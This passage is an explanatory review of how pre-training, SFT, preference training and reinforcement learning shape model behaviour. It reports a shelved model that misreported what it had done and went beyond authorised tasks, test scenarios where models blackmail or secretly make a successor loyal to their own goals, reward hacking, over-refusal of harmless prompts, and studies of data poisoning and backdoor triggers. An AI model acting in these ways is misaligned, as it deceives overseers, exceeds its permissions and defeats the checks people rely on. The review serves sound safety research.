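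The writing model then produced a group of responses to each prompt. The software picked one at random as a reference, and the judge compared the others with it. Responses that beat the reference got +1, and the rest got −1. With right-or-wrong rewards, a model learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. Comparison avoids this problem because, among eight weak stories, some are usually better than others, and the judge can pick them out. The model must still be able to write a story of some kind.

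Jia and colleagues report that the model improved steadily and was less prone to exploit its reward than one trained with an ordinary reward model. In writing tasks, models trained the ordinary way often exploit the reward by explaining at length how well their responses meet the request. The result is evidence that zero RL can work on preferences, but it has limits. The progress in their plots is measured by another reward model's scores. The judge was first trained with SFT on 1,000 examples containing critiques by Anthropic's Claude. The base model is from the generation after Qwen2.5 and may have been as ready to answer questions as Qwen2.5 was. The team trained a second model, Writing-R1, from an SFT checkpoint rather than a base model.

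DeepSeek was more cautious with preference rewards, using them only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage. When the team trained for longer against the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. They write that scaling up pure reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward. For those tasks, they used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

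### Harmlessness and honesty

None of the zero-RL models discussed here was rewarded for being harmless. DeepSeek's safety comparisons cover R1, whose training included a reward model based on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe, but not R1-Zero. So these experiments can't show whether a base model would learn to refuse dangerous requests without first seeing examples of refusals. A base model could earn a harmlessness reward without being useful, for example by responding to a request for a bomb recipe with a list of unrelated questions. The reward would have to favour a clear refusal over that kind of response, and a helpful answer when the request is innocent. The base model would also have to produce clear refusals and helpful answers often enough for training to reinforce them.

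Rewarding correct answers can also work against honesty. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1-Zero answered 30.3% of the questions correctly and its base model 20.1%, but those figures don't measure how often either model admitted to not knowing. Tang and colleagues quote reasoning in which their model can't make sense of a badly worded problem, decides to "wing it" and answers 2. If 2 matches the answer key, the guess earns as much as a proper derivation.

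## What later stages fail to remove and what they erase

A training stage directly optimizes a model only on the kinds of text in its own data. If the prompts for a preference stage all ask for advice or stories, nothing in the loss measures how well the model translates French. But every stage adjusts the same weights, so training on advice can still change the translations. Later training can therefore leave an earlier fault in place or damage an ability that an earlier stage taught.

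### Where expressed values come from

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed the opinions that models express through SFT and preference training. They started from four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to checkpoints saved along the way. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. They define a model's value on topic $T$ as its average stance,

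$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,], \qquad s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}.$$

The drift over a stage is the change in one of these three probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

SFT changed the models' stances early and sometimes by a lot. After SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. After SFT on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer hardly rose, but that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts match the most common stance in each dataset, though neither dataset was meant to teach opinions about immigration. The researchers estimate that 72% of the relevant examples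 in WildChat are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive.

The researchers then trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. They report "minimal to no value drift". These are the changes in the probability of a supportive answer after training on UltraFeedback:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
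| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

"Minimal" seems too strong for some of these shifts, because SimPO's shift on immigration is larger than the one from SFT on Alpaca. The figures support the weaker claim that preference training moved the models less than SFT on WildChat did.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect of preference training on values to the preference pairs. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected responses usually take much the same stance and differ in tone or length, so they provide little signal about values. To test this, they generated supporting and opposing responses to 9,453 prompts. When the supporting response was preferred, DPO produced a drift of 0.53 towards support on immigration, SimPO 0.15 and PPO none. When the opposing response was preferred, DPO moved the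 model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO hardly moved it in either direction, probably because of the KL penalty, since a weaker penalty allowed more drift. So preference training can change values that came from SFT, but only if the two responses in a pair express different values and the method lets the policy move far enough.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar pattern in commercial models. The team ran SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared them with the production models, which had been through every training stage. The scores were very similar on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, alignment dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The team warn against assuming that this holds for other model families or for future versions of Gemini. The result also doesn't show that reinforcement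 learning has no influence on these properties. Another model wrote the responses used for SFT, and if that model had been through reinforcement learning, its responses would carry some of the effects.

### What survives from pre-training

Neither of these studies isolates the contribution of pre-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) does this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people. It considers pre-training, the fine-tuning data and the randomness of a training run as possible sources. The researchers scored each fine-tuned model on a range of biases and looked at which models had similar scores across them. Pre-training was the main cause, and randomness added a little variation.

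This study and *Value Drifts* measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Instruction data contains many responses that take a position, and probably few that show how to ignore a misleading number in a question. SFT would then train opinions much more directly than these biases. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Researchers can run a cleaner experiment by contaminating the data deliberately, because they then know exactly what they added. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pre-trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They altered 0.1% of the data to teach each model one of four unwanted behaviours, then trained the models on clean data with SFT and DPO. Three behaviours measurably survived: producing gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, repeating a private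 prompt in response to such a phrase, and favouring particular products or false claims in comparisons.

The gibberish survived later training even when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was altered. When the phrase was absent, the contaminated models wrote as fluently as the clean ones, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem.

The fourth behaviour was complying with harmful requests when a phrase appeared. After safety training, these models were no less safe than clean ones by the researchers' measure, although the phrase still often made their output incoherent. The difference may come from the later data, which included many harmful requests with safe responses. It presumably never included the phrase that set off the gibberish, so no update acted on that behaviour directly. Another reason, Zhang and colleagues suggest, is that their models had too little pre-training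 to learn such a complicated behaviour properly.

Studies of behaviours planted during fine-tuning also give mixed results. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that safety training could fail to remove a planted behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, DPO on clean data deactivated a behaviour planted during SFT, in models of three sizes. Developers therefore can't assume that later training will either remove a fault or leave it in place. They have to test for the fault, which is hard if they don't know what triggers it.

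### Do tuned models spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound means that the more thoroughly a model has been aligned, the faster further training can reverse the alignment.

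Their theory treats a language model as a way to compress text, since text with a high probability takes fewer bits to store. Let $D_p$ be the pre-training data, $D_a$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. Write $k = |D_p|/|D_a|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_a|$, and let $\gamma_p$ and $\gamma_a$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two sets, after normalisation. Under some assumptions about how the data are distributed,

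$$\frac{d\gamma_a}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\, \frac{d\gamma_p}{dl}\right).$$

If there is 10,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, adding new data worsens the fit to the alignment data on the order of 10,000 times as fast as it worsens the fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

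The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, which seriously limits how well it applies to a training chain. In a chain, the model trains on one dataset after another, and if it trains long enough on only the new data, it could forget both earlier sets. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

To test for rebound, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were close to their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

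Large updates could be a simpler explanation for why safety falls so quickly. SFT makes the largest updates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and a thoroughly aligned model assigns very low probability to unsafe answers. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links reversion to these examples, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the fine-tuning targets. But large updates wouldn't explain why models with more safety training ended up less safe than models with less of it.

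The evidence for resistance is weaker. The researchers saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained each one on responses written by the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). They conclude that a model returns to its earlier behavior more easily than it moves away from it. The difference could also arise because earlier checkpoints write more predictable text or because later ones have learned more. The warning that a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo alignment doesn't depend on the spring theory.

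### Why a shared starting point matters

A model can also pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait, which Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known experiment, a teacher model that had been told to love owls wrote lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those lists became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Traits generally passed from teacher to student only when both had started from the same model.

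A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student both start from $\theta_0$, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that describes how a model's output scores on text $x$ respond to small changes in the weights around $\theta_0$. The teacher's scores then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

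$$s = \eta\, J(x)^\top J(x)\, \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \langle s, \Delta \rangle = \eta\, \|J(x)\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever $x$ is about. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step towards liking owls, copying the teacher's numbers can bring a little of the same change. When the two models start from different weights, the gap between their scores mostly reflects their separate training histories, and the guarantee no longer holds. (The calculation covers one small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many and usually learns from sampled tokens instead of full scores.)

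This is a problem for developers who use one of their own models to write SFT data for the next. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes bad traits that survive even when examples of them are filtered out of the data. One is date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026. Another is a willingness to use blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

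The team fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied only which model had written the responses. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, but not when the team used the original Olmo responses, which came from other developers' models. For date confusion, the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date mattered most. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with the Olmo ones removed the trait, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

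The model needed examples of different behaviour in those situations. Without them, it seems to have followed the behaviour implied by the rest of Gemini's responses. Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation because the teacher and student had different starting weights. Hidden traits spread more easily between models that share a starting point, but they can also spread without one.

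### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for abilities that a model loses in the course of alignment. After reinforcement learning, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Their remedy was to keep predicting pre-training text during reinforcement learning. To do this, they added one term to the usual KL-penalised objective:

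$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $\gamma$ now sets the weight of the pre-training text $z$. Each update then combines a gradient from the reward with one from ordinary next-token prediction. This reduced the losses on the benchmarks, though it didn't remove all of them.

A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well as mixing in pre-training text, probably because the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. If few of those prompts ask for a translation, the penalty does little to preserve the model's ability to translate. Pre-training text covers a much wider range of subjects and skills, but it also contains whatever faults the developers hoped to train away, so mixing it in can help preserve those too.

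### Losses across four stages

Modern chains have more stages than InstructGPT's, and therefore more chances to forget. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, then on answering questions with a search tool, then on customer service for online shops, and finally on following instructions. They used only reinforcement learning for mathematics and instruction following. For the two stages with tools, they ran SFT first to teach the format. The table gives the score on one test for each skill:

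| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Search | Online shops | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After online shops | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The search stage did little harm to performance in mathematics, but the shopping stage then erased almost all the gains in both mathematics and search. How much a model forgets therefore depends a lot on which task comes next.

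The last row suggests that some of the lost skill was still in the weights. The search score more than doubled in the final stage, even though that stage had no search tasks. Part of this came from a general benefit of instruction training, since a base model given only that stage scored 26.4 on search. The mathematics result is harder to explain that way, because the base model given only instruction training scored zero, while the model that had been through all four stages rose from 6.0 to 10.2. A model that scores low after a later stage may therefore have lost a skill, stopped using it, or used it in the wrong format.

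Wang and colleagues also had each later checkpoint predict text written by the mathematics checkpoint. Where the mathematics checkpoint had given one token a high probability, the later checkpoints nearly always predicted the same token. Most of the changes were in the small share of positions where it had spread probability across several tokens. A few different tokens at those positions could still lead to a wrong solution. The study covers one small base model and one order of tasks, so the size of the losses may differ in other training sequences.

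### When refusals lose their quality

A preference stage can damage behaviour that SFT has just taught, even when both stages target the same task. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in Hausa, a West African language. They machine-translated 10,000 harmful prompts and their responses from English and corrected 3,000 by hand. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model, with either SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO.

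Google's Gemini judged the responses to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Refusal quality runs from 0 to 1 and measures how good the Hausa is:

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal quality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.021 | 0.256 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.238 | 0.180 |
| SFT then DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.023 | 0.255 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.350 | 0.260 |
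| SFT then DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.036 | 0.235 |

All five models scored perfectly on refusing harmful prompts. The untuned model did so mostly because its Hausa was too weak to produce anything harmful, so refusal rates alone are not reliable evidence of safety. SFT made the refusals more fluent but also made the model refuse harmless prompts too often. DPO reduced these false refusals but erased nearly all the gain in fluency.

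Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this to the DPO loss, which rewards a gap between two responses rather than good Hausa as such. That would explain why DPO failed to improve the language, but not why the language got so much worse. The DPO models are close to the untuned model in every column, so DPO may instead have mostly undone the SFT. The same pattern would appear if the changes from SFT hadn't carried over properly into the DPO runs. Comparing the weights could help distinguish these explanations.

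### Replay, on-policy training and merging

Mixing pre-training text into reinforcement learning is a form of replay. Replay is harder when the old stage was reinforcement learning with tools, because the developers would have to keep every old environment and reward running. A cheaper version saves good responses from specialist models and uses them for SFT at the end of the chain. Wang and colleagues compared this with three other remedies:

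| Method | Mathematics | Search | Online shops | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages in sequence | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Then SFT on saved responses | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Average of the four checkpoints | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Separate added weights for each task | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

SFT on saved responses restored mathematics and search ability but badly damaged instruction following. On-policy distillation recovered nearly as much with smaller losses elsewhere. In this method, the current model writes a response, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards those of the earlier checkpoint that specialises in that kind of task.

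The usual measure of the difference between student and teacher, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$, only weakly penalizes the student for dropping some of the teacher's options. Suppose the teacher divides its probability equally between two search queries. A student that always picks the first query has a divergence of only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}})$ would be infinite because the student gives the second query no probability. The researchers therefore added a $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}})$ term at positions where the teacher was unsure. They argue that without it, the variety of the student's outputs collapses on search tasks and training breaks down.

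Training on the model's own responses tends to change the weights less, since most of the text is already likely under the current policy. In this study, SFT typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. But small changes don't guarantee that a model keeps its earlier abilities. Even with reinforcement learning throughout, the mathematics score of the model trained only on instructions fell from 6.5 to zero. On-policy distillation has the further advantage of training the model on the old tasks again.

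The last method in the table does best on three of the four tests, with help from an SFT phase on saved responses. After that phase, it trains a separate set of LoRA weights for each task and adds a router that chooses among them. This avoids much of the conflict between tasks by no longer using one set of weights for all of them. Developers of larger models seem to have preferred distillation so far. According to Wang and colleagues, GLM-5 uses it as a last step to repair regressions, and DeepSeek-V4 uses it to combine specialists into one model.

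### Training on examples and preferences together

Another way to avoid forgetting between SFT and preference training is to combine them. Fernando and colleagues argued in 2024 that running the two in sequence gives a worse compromise than optimising both losses together, and proposed methods that switch between the losses during training.

A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows how a later stage can undo an earlier one. Suppose the SFT loss is $\theta^2$ and the preference loss is $(\theta - 1)^2$. SFT brings the weight to 0. A preference stage that runs to completion then takes it to 1, where the SFT loss is 1 and the total is also 1. Joint training settles at 0.5, where each loss is 0.25 and the total is 0.5. Real preference stages usually stop early or penalize moving away from the SFT model, so they forget less than this example suggests. Networks with billions of weights may also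 be able to nearly minimize both losses at once.

The case for joint training depends on what the second stage would otherwise destroy. Gorbatovski and colleagues got weaker results from ORPO, but their experiment doesn't settle whether joint training prevents that loss. ORPO's SFT term trains the model on the preferred responses already in the pairs, so it doesn't protect any separate skill, and they measured chat quality rather than forgetting. The Hausa experiment would be a better test, because an SFT term would have kept rewarding fluent refusals while the preference term taught the model when to refuse. However, Lemofouet and colleagues compared only the sequential versions.

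Joint training is also less practical, because developers need both datasets at the same time and have to choose how much weight each loss gets. With separate stages, they can check the SFT model first and try several preference datasets on it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and going back a stage

OpenAI faced a trade-off of this kind with a commercial model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September 2026, the company said that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in OpenAI's own tests than the previous one had. In some of those tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*,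 cites a New York Times report that the model didn't meet safety standards.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model had nonetheless improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". One possible cause here is a reward that counts only finished tasks, because a model would earn nothing for stopping to ask permission and might earn the full reward by carrying on without it. This is a guess, since neither Rai nor NDTV Profit says which stage of training was responsible. They also don't say whether OpenAI will keep the base model and repeat the reinforcement learning.

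If the fault did come from reinforcement learning, going back to the checkpoint before that stage would remove it completely, whereas further training on the finished model might only suppress the behaviour in the situations that training covers. But by going back, the developers would also lose everything useful the stage taught, such as persistence on hard tasks, and would have to pay for the training again. They would also need to change the reward or the tasks, or the new run would probably produce a similar model.

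Returning to an earlier checkpoint doesn't fix faults the checkpoint already has. A base model keeps the biases and contamination from its pre-training data, however many times its developers repeat the later stages. A new model could also acquire the discarded model's habits if the discarded model wrote some of the SFT examples, and the Gemini experiments suggest that deleting the examples that obviously show those habits might not prevent this.

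Before going back to an earlier checkpoint, developers therefore need to find out where the fault first appeared. They can run the same tests on each saved checkpoint, but earlier checkpoints are harder to test. A base model may not be able to follow instructions or use tools, in which case the tests can't show whether it would exceed its instructions or lie about what it had done. A clean result at that stage may mean only that the model can't yet show the fault.

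## Putting alignment data into pre-training

Some faults from pre-training survive every later stage, so developers might do better to change the pre-training data than to wait for the alignment stage. People sometimes call this "alignment from scratch", a phrase that covers several methods. Developers can filter out text that could teach something harmful, or keep it but label or rewrite it. They can also add new text about how AI systems behave.

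In nearly all of these experiments, the network still learns by predicting text, which avoids the sampling problem that makes preference training from random weights impractical. People's preferences still play a part, but as judgements of existing text rather than of the model's outputs.

### Conditional training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five ways of using such judgements. The most successful was conditional training. The researchers split each document into sentences (or lines, for code) and gave each one a score. For offensive language, the score came from a classifier trained on labelled comments. They put a "good" tag before every segment that passed a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. "The bus leaves at nine" would get the good tag, and "Only an idiot would miss it" the bad one. They then trained on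 everything with the usual loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n),$$

where $x^i$ is a segment and $c^i$ its tag. To generate text, they started the model with the good tag.

Suppose 2% of the sentences on a forum are abusive and the classifier catches 90% of them. An ordinary model would imitate the forum and write abuse 2% of the time. After the good tag, a perfectly trained conditional model would do so about 0.2% of the time, because of the abusive sentences the classifier missed. The Bayesian account of RLHF describes a similar kind of conditioning, but this method uses labelled text instead of samples from the model. The model also still learns from the bad sentences, so a rude comment about a bus strike can teach it that there was a strike.

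The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which was small even in 2023. Their output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pre-training and 0.0011 after conditional training. The other two tasks were to avoid printing personal information and to follow a style guide for Python code. Filtering also reduced unwanted output a lot, but on these two tasks it weakened the model more than any other method. Two methods borrowed from reinforcement learning gave more weight to high-scoring segments, without any sampling. They barely improved the scores and made the models noticeably less capable.

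Korbak and colleagues compared this with the usual order by taking checkpoints from ordinary pre-training after 50% and 90% of the data and using feedback only for the rest. On personal information, the misalignment score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the second half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. The models trained with feedback throughout also held up better against hostile prompts. On personal information, such a model took ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts to reach the level of misalignment that a fine-tuned one reached after one round, but the attacks were still getting more effective when the test ended.

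This comparison can't separate the timing of feedback from its amount, since the model trained with feedback throughout saw two to ten times as many labelled tokens. The same automatic scorers labelled the data and graded the results, so the evaluation would miss any problem that a scorer missed during labelling. The researchers left out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the standard method, because they couldn't get competitive results from it. They later fine-tuned their models on language-understanding tasks but measured only accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether the lower toxicity persists after SFT or preference training.

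Producing the labels takes fairly little compute, because a small classifier can do it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also cites later work that got good results on toxicity by tagging only a fraction of the pre-training data.

### Removing harmful text or rewriting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on data they scored for safety from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote moderately unsafe passages to add context. In their example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. This rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens. The researchers turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, then turned those dialogues into "moral education" articles about why such requests are harmful.

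They also scattered a warning tag through unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to be followed by the tag. Conditional training, by contrast, starts from a good tag.

Before any fine-tuning, the ordinary base model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11%. Instruction tuning that included refusals brought both close to zero, so at that point the early work seemed to make no difference. The difference returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests:

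| Pre-training data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Adding the warning tags to pre-training brought the rate down to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers added them only in instruction tuning. The benefit therefore survived SFT, mostly by making safety training harder to wear away. Maini and colleagues didn't apply preference training. The comparison also doesn't show whether a simpler remedy, mixing some refusals into the mathematics data, would work.

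The second row is the main evidence against relying on filtering alone. A model that has never read about a fraud may not recognise a request to help with one. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a related result. Adding toxic text to pre-training made the base model more toxic, but after the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, the one trained on 10% toxic text was less toxic than the one trained on clean data. SFT and DPO also seemed to work better on models that had seen toxic text.

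The case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. In the strictest version, a blocklist removed 8% to 10% of the documents. Filtering should make the missing knowledge harder to bring out by later fine-tuning, because the model never had it. The version that best resisted tampering also had two safeguards added after pre-training, so its resistance didn't come from filtering alone.

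### Text about how AI systems behave

Text from the internet includes a great deal about AI systems, including many stories in which they deceive people or refuse to be switched off. A model trained on this text might draw on those stories when it has to continue a text as "an AI assistant". Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

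They first wrote questions that describe a dilemma and offer an AI two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of these questions, other language models wrote thousands of documents each, including news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which an AI faces a similar choice. About 1% of the training tokens came from these documents, with either aligned or misaligned behaviour throughout. The researchers held back 1,503 further questions, for which nobody generated documents. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

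| Pre-training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence that training on web text made it misbehave. Its choices may have been close to random. But the filtered model's lower rate suggests that existing text about AI has some influence. Filtering helped in this study, unlike in the safety experiment, but adding good examples helped much more.

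All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When asked in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained on aligned examples did so 9% of the time. This is the clearest evidence so far that an effect of pre-training data can survive preference training. However, the safety data in SFT and DPO mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, so a preference stage aimed at deception and power-seeking might have closed more of the gap.

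The model pre-trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary model after SFT and DPO. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour in pre-training may make it easier to train away, as in the toxicity experiment. This result complicates the idea that models simply copy the AI systems described in their training data.

The test is limited because picking the better of two written actions is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and the models were too weak to be tested on long tasks. Models trained on extra documents about aligned AI also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on seven ability benchmarks. The training runs weren't repeated, so it is hard to say how much of this drop was chance. The extra documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

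### When to begin

Adding the data only near the end of base training would take much less compute. Tice and colleagues tried this by training the ordinary base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents about aligned AI. After SFT and DPO, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout, which used about ten times as many tokens from them.

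In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced the rewritten text, refusals and warning tags from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and added this material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Each model saw only safe text until the material was added.

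The best time to introduce the material depended on how the model generated its responses. With ordinary sampling, the models that got the material after 20% or 60% were the safest, both as base models and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning was best at all three points. This may be because SafeBeam relies on a link between the warning tag and harmful text, and an early start gives the model longer to learn it. However, when tested with hostile strings of text optimised against each model, SafeBeam did better with a start at 20% or 60%.

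Starting earlier also means seeing more safety data, but the amount can't fully explain the results, since those with ordinary sampling didn't improve steadily as it increased. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge before it can absorb safety data, but they haven't tested this. The spread they report for ordinary sampling comes from generating responses repeatedly, so it doesn't show how much a second pre-training run would change the ranking. They found that the benefits lasted through SFT, but didn't try preference training.

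### Alignment documents in mid-training

If the data can go in late, developers can experiment on a base model they already have. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes such an experiment from March 2026. The model was the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, a second on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning.

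The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but with smaller gaps, and the damage from the misaligned documents tended to fade during reasoning training. In realistic chats, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents performed similarly, usually as well as or better than the model trained on neither. The misaligned-document model did better than the aligned-document model on one test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Average scores didn't differ significantly on tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI deliberately left safety training out of the later stages, so these results don't show how the documents would interact with it.

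Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report a better result at Anthropic. They trained a base model on stories about AI systems that act admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how its models should think and behave. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary chats. Training on the documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in a fictional scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. The researchers say the gains in alignment lasted through reinforcement learning.

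The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Anthropic's documents explain principles and describe a character, whereas OpenAI's show an AI making a particular choice. This difference could matter because Kutasov and colleagues found in separate SFT experiments that examples with good reasons worked much better than examples of good behaviour alone. Training on just 3 million tokens of chats in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma cut its rate of misbehaviour on three similar tests to about 1%. The early documents may therefore be useful, but well-written SFT data is a strong alternative.

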